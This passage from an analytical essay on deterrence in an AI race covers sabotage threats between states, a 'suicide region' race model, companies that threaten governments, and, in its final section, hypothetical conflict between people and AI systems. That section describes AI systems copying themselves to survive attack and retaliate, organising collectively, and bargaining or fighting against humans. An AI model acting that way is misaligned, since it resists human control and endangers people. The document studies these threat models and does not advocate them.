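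The state threatening sabotage also has to fear retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, which left open a nuclear response to a severe enough cyberattack. In the threshold model, whether China should take that risk depends on how much it fears American AI. If its leaders see a 10% chance that an American superintelligence would end their rule, which the model counts as a loss of 950, they should accept a nuclear risk of up to 9.5% to prevent it. If Washington values the lead at 50, it will accept a risk of only 4.6% and should back down. But if China's leaders put the chance at 1%, they should accept a nuclear risk of less than 1%, and Washington can ignore the threat.

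China's leaders have less reason to sabotage American AI if they are confident that their nuclear weapons would survive an attack. The threat of such sabotage, known as Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), therefore matters most when a government has lost that confidence, rightly or wrongly. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) warns that other countries could be tempted to start a preventive conflict if they expect the United States to gain a lead in AI.

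Delaney's later review of the debate, *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, gives a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If China did expect this, Delaney puts the chance that it would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage at 60%, and the chance that Washington would then back down at 60%. The chance of all three happening is therefore about 25%. The figures are personal judgements, but they show how a plan with three fairly likely steps can still be unlikely to work.

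Some of MAIM's critics want to make AI projects harder to destroy. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's projects, while hiding, dispersing and defending their own. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends an AI industry that could withstand an attack. A country whose projects can survive sabotage has less reason to strike first in a panic. But a well-protected project is also harder to stop if its owner does seek domination.

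*AI Security Priorities* (2026) describes the United States' lack of a strategy for deterring theft and sabotage of its AI as a significant gap. It recommends that the country commit to specific responses, such as sanctions, but describe them less exactly in public.

### The "Suicide Region"

A model from December 2025 suggests that fear of catastrophe may not restrain an AI race at all. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, starts from a nuclear first strike. Let V be the prize, I the cost of acting, D the damage from retaliation and p the chance of disarming the rival. Striking is worthwhile only if the prize exceeds

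V* = (I + (1 − p)D) / p.

With I = 1 and D = 1,000, V* is about 11 when p is 99% and 1,002 when p is 50%. Greater damage raises the threshold because a state that holds back avoids the damage.

In Tan's AI race, a state that holds back can still suffer the catastrophe. Two states compete to deploy a very powerful AI system first. With probability q the system stays under control and the winner takes the whole prize. Otherwise it ruins both states equally. The expected payoffs are

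first state to deploy: qV − (1 − q)D − I

other state: −(1 − q)D.

The term for ruin is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a state compares them, and the state deploys if V is more than I/q, however large D is. With q = 90%, I = 1 and D = 1,000, it deploys for any prize above 1.1, although it expects to lose overall unless the prize exceeds 112. Tan calls the range between those two values the "suicide region". For a prize of 50, neither state loses anything if both hold back, but if one deploys, the first to do so can expect to lose 56 and the other 100, so each would rather go first than let the other do so.

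Mutual distrust adds to the pressure to deploy first. If each state thinks its own AI system has a 90% chance of staying under control and its rival's has only an 80% chance, each would want to deploy first even if doing so brought no other advantage.

Tan says no nuclear-style brake exists because the loser of an AI race cannot strike back and waiting does not protect it from ruin. The cancellation depends on a further assumption, that if one state waits, the other is certain to deploy an equally dangerous system. Relaxing it a little makes a large difference. The table keeps the same figures and varies the chance that the rival deploys:

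| Chance that the rival deploys if this state waits | Smallest prize worth deploying for |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1.1 |
| 90% | 12 |
| 50% | 57 |
| 0% | 112 |

With even a 10% chance that the rival would hold back, the smallest prize worth deploying for is eleven times as large, and it again rises with D. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) find it implausible that a rival is certain to race, and argue that a state can influence what its rival does. In an earlier RAND model, restraint can also be stable when the danger from uncontrolled AI outweighs the advantage of going first. Tan replies that the RAND model describes the choice before a race begins, while his own describes a race already under way. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) also lets states choose between racing and pausing, and finds that self-interest could lead them to a moratorium.

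The claim that the loser of an AI race could not strike back is also doubtful. If great powers keep the ability to retaliate, as most nuclear specialists expect, the winner would not take everything. But surviving missiles would not stop an AI system that had escaped its developers' control, because nuclear threats cannot deter an accident.

Tan proposes either imposing a large penalty on a state that deploys an unsafe system or sharing the prize. With these figures, the loser would have to receive just under half of the prize. But a winner strong enough to dominate its rivals could break a promise to share, much as a stronger state could break its promises to a disarmed North Korea.

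### Companies and small groups

A large technology company can be much richer than North Korea, and a small group with advanced AI might one day make weapons that only states can make now. Neither is likely to be able to deter attack as North Korea does.

Among non-nuclear threats, biological weapons come closest to nuclear weapons in the damage they could do. They could kill as many people as a nuclear weapon, and a group could hide them more easily than a missile. But a contagious disease would also reach the group's own members and supporters, so the threat is believable mainly from people who expect to die anyway. The group would also find it hard to prove that the weapon works without using it. A government that takes the threat seriously may decide that leaving the group alone is more dangerous than acting against it.

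In March 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had money, scientists and laboratories, released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway, apparently to disrupt an expected police raid. The attack killed more than a dozen people, and the police raided the cult's buildings two days later. The attack made the state more determined to destroy the cult, though it was not a real test of deterrence because the cult had made no open threat.

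Cyberattacks can do serious economic harm, and AI is making them cheaper. But an attacker who demonstrates a weakness gives the victim a chance to fix it. In 2022 the criminal group Conti disrupted Costa Rica's tax and customs systems, demanded up to $20 million and threatened to overthrow the government. Costa Rica has no army, yet it refused to pay, and its government survived. Criminals often extort money from companies this way, but money is a much smaller demand than immunity from arrest.

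The best historical example of a small group deterring a stronger state with conventional weapons is the Lebanese movement Hezbollah. After its 2006 war with Israel, it built up well over 100,000 rockets and missiles, and fear of them probably helped prevent another full-scale war for years. Hezbollah also had territory, thousands of fighters and Iran's support. But in September 2024 Israel killed its leader, Hassan Nasrallah, and many of its commanders, and then invaded southern Lebanon. A large force of drones might offer a small group similar protection for a while, but the factories and stores would be hard to hide from a determined state.

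The risk a state will accept depends heavily on how much damage it faces. In the threshold model, a state would accept a 40% risk of suffering 1% of the damage a nuclear attack would cause. If it cared five times as much about winning, as it might when the challenge is on its own soil, it would accept an 80% risk.

A company is also vulnerable because its home government controls the territory where it operates. The United States would need an army to arrest Kim, but it could send police to arrest a chief executive or cut off the company's electricity. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a hypothetical robotics company that catches a foreign country's drones spying and attacks that country's drone bases. When the company's own government sends police, the frightened executives secretly launch a cyberattack on the government, which traces the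 attack and responds with military force. Secret attacks cannot deter anyone, but if a company threatened its government openly, the government would have a strong reason to seize it.

Companies have another kind of power because governments depend on them. In 2022 Elon Musk refused a Ukrainian request to extend his Starlink satellite service to Crimea for a drone attack on Russian ships. A company whose AI ran hospitals or supplied an army could threaten to switch the AI off. The government could respond by taking over the company, if enough staff kept working or someone else could run the systems.

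A company is safer from foreign states, because invading its headquarters would mean invading its home country. American nuclear weapons therefore help protect an American company, but the president decides when to use them. Private companies make many of the decisions about American AI, which complicates Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), because a Chinese threat to Washington works only if Washington can make those companies stop the work China objects to.

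### AI systems acting for themselves

Future AI systems might pursue their own goals and come into conflict with people. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (Goldstein, 2025) applies Fearon's model of war between states to this conflict. War destroys things that both sides could have shared, so there is usually a bargain that both prefer. Suppose people and AI systems are competing for 100 units of resources, each side has an even chance of winning, and each would lose 20 units by fighting, whoever wins. Each side can then expect an average of 30 units from war, so both should prefer any division that gives each of them more than 30.

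Goldstein thinks such bargains could easily fail. People and AI systems might disagree about who would win, because AI abilities are hard to measure and nobody has fought such a war. If each side thinks it has an 80% chance of winning, each will demand at least 60 of the 100 units, so no split will satisfy both.

Rapid improvement in AI is a further obstacle. Suppose AI systems have a 50% chance of winning a war today and will have a 95% chance next year. Next year they will demand at least 75 units, leaving people with 25 at most. People who expect that would do better to fight now, which would give them an expected 30 units. AI systems could promise not to use their later strength, but they would have no obvious way to make the promise binding.

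The United States can leave North Korea alone partly because North Korea will never overtake it. A rapidly improving AI system could not offer the same reassurance, so a threat meant to keep people away might persuade them to attack sooner. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) describes a simple game in which people either trust an AI system or act against it first, and the system either cooperates or fights. If the system gains at least as much by fighting as by cooperating, the only stable outcome is conflict. Expecting an attack also makes fighting more attractive to the system.

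Copying itself would help an AI system survive an attack and retaliate. If an attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each of 100 copies, and the outcomes are independent, it has only a 0.6% chance of destroying them all, compared with 21% for 30 North Korean launchers. But stored copies can't run without suitable computers, so the number of usable data centres may matter more than the number of copies.

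Copying AI systems also makes it harder to know who is making a threat. If one copy promises not to attack, people need to know whether the promise binds the others. Goldstein thinks AI systems could organise by holding online votes, pooling money or punishing members that broke the rules, but until they organised in some way like this, people would have nobody to make a deal with.

It is harder still to know what would deter an AI system. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) argues that deterrence may fail against an uncontrolled AI, because such a system would probably not respond to threats as people do. That may be too strong, since a system that can plan towards a goal should take account of anything likely to prevent it from reaching that goal. But people may not know what the goal is. Threatening to delete one copy would do little to deter a system whose only goal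 was a task another copy could finish. Threatening to destroy every computer it might use would be more serious, but carrying out that threat would also do enormous harm to the people who made it.

Human enemies sometimes limit a war by sparing each other's cities, civilians and prisoners, or by staying behind a border. Goldstein points out that AI systems may have none of these, so neither side would have an obvious place to stop. He suggests giving AI systems some physical territory, which would also give them something to lose.

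Trade might work better than threats. The law professor Peter Salib and Goldstein argue that if AI systems could own property and make contracts, humans and AIs would both gain from continued peace. They exclude the most capable systems, which "may simply not need anything from humans". *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) models that case. In the model, people have leverage over an AI that doesn't care about them only if the AI depends on them or they can do it enough damage.

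Suppose AI makes resources ten times as productive, so that people need only a tenth of them to live as well as before. An AI system that no longer needed people would have reason to leave them that tenth only if it would lose more than a tenth of its potential output in a conflict. If people could destroy 20 units of output, a system producing 100 would lose 20%, but one producing 10,000 would lose only 0.2%.

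Growing richer hasn't made the United States any more willing to lose Los Angeles, so it hasn't weakened Kim Jong Un's nuclear threat in that way. But an AI system with no citizens might treat a ruined data centre as just equipment to replace. People could still deter it as long as it relied on something it couldn't quickly rebuild, such as the few factories that make the most advanced chips.
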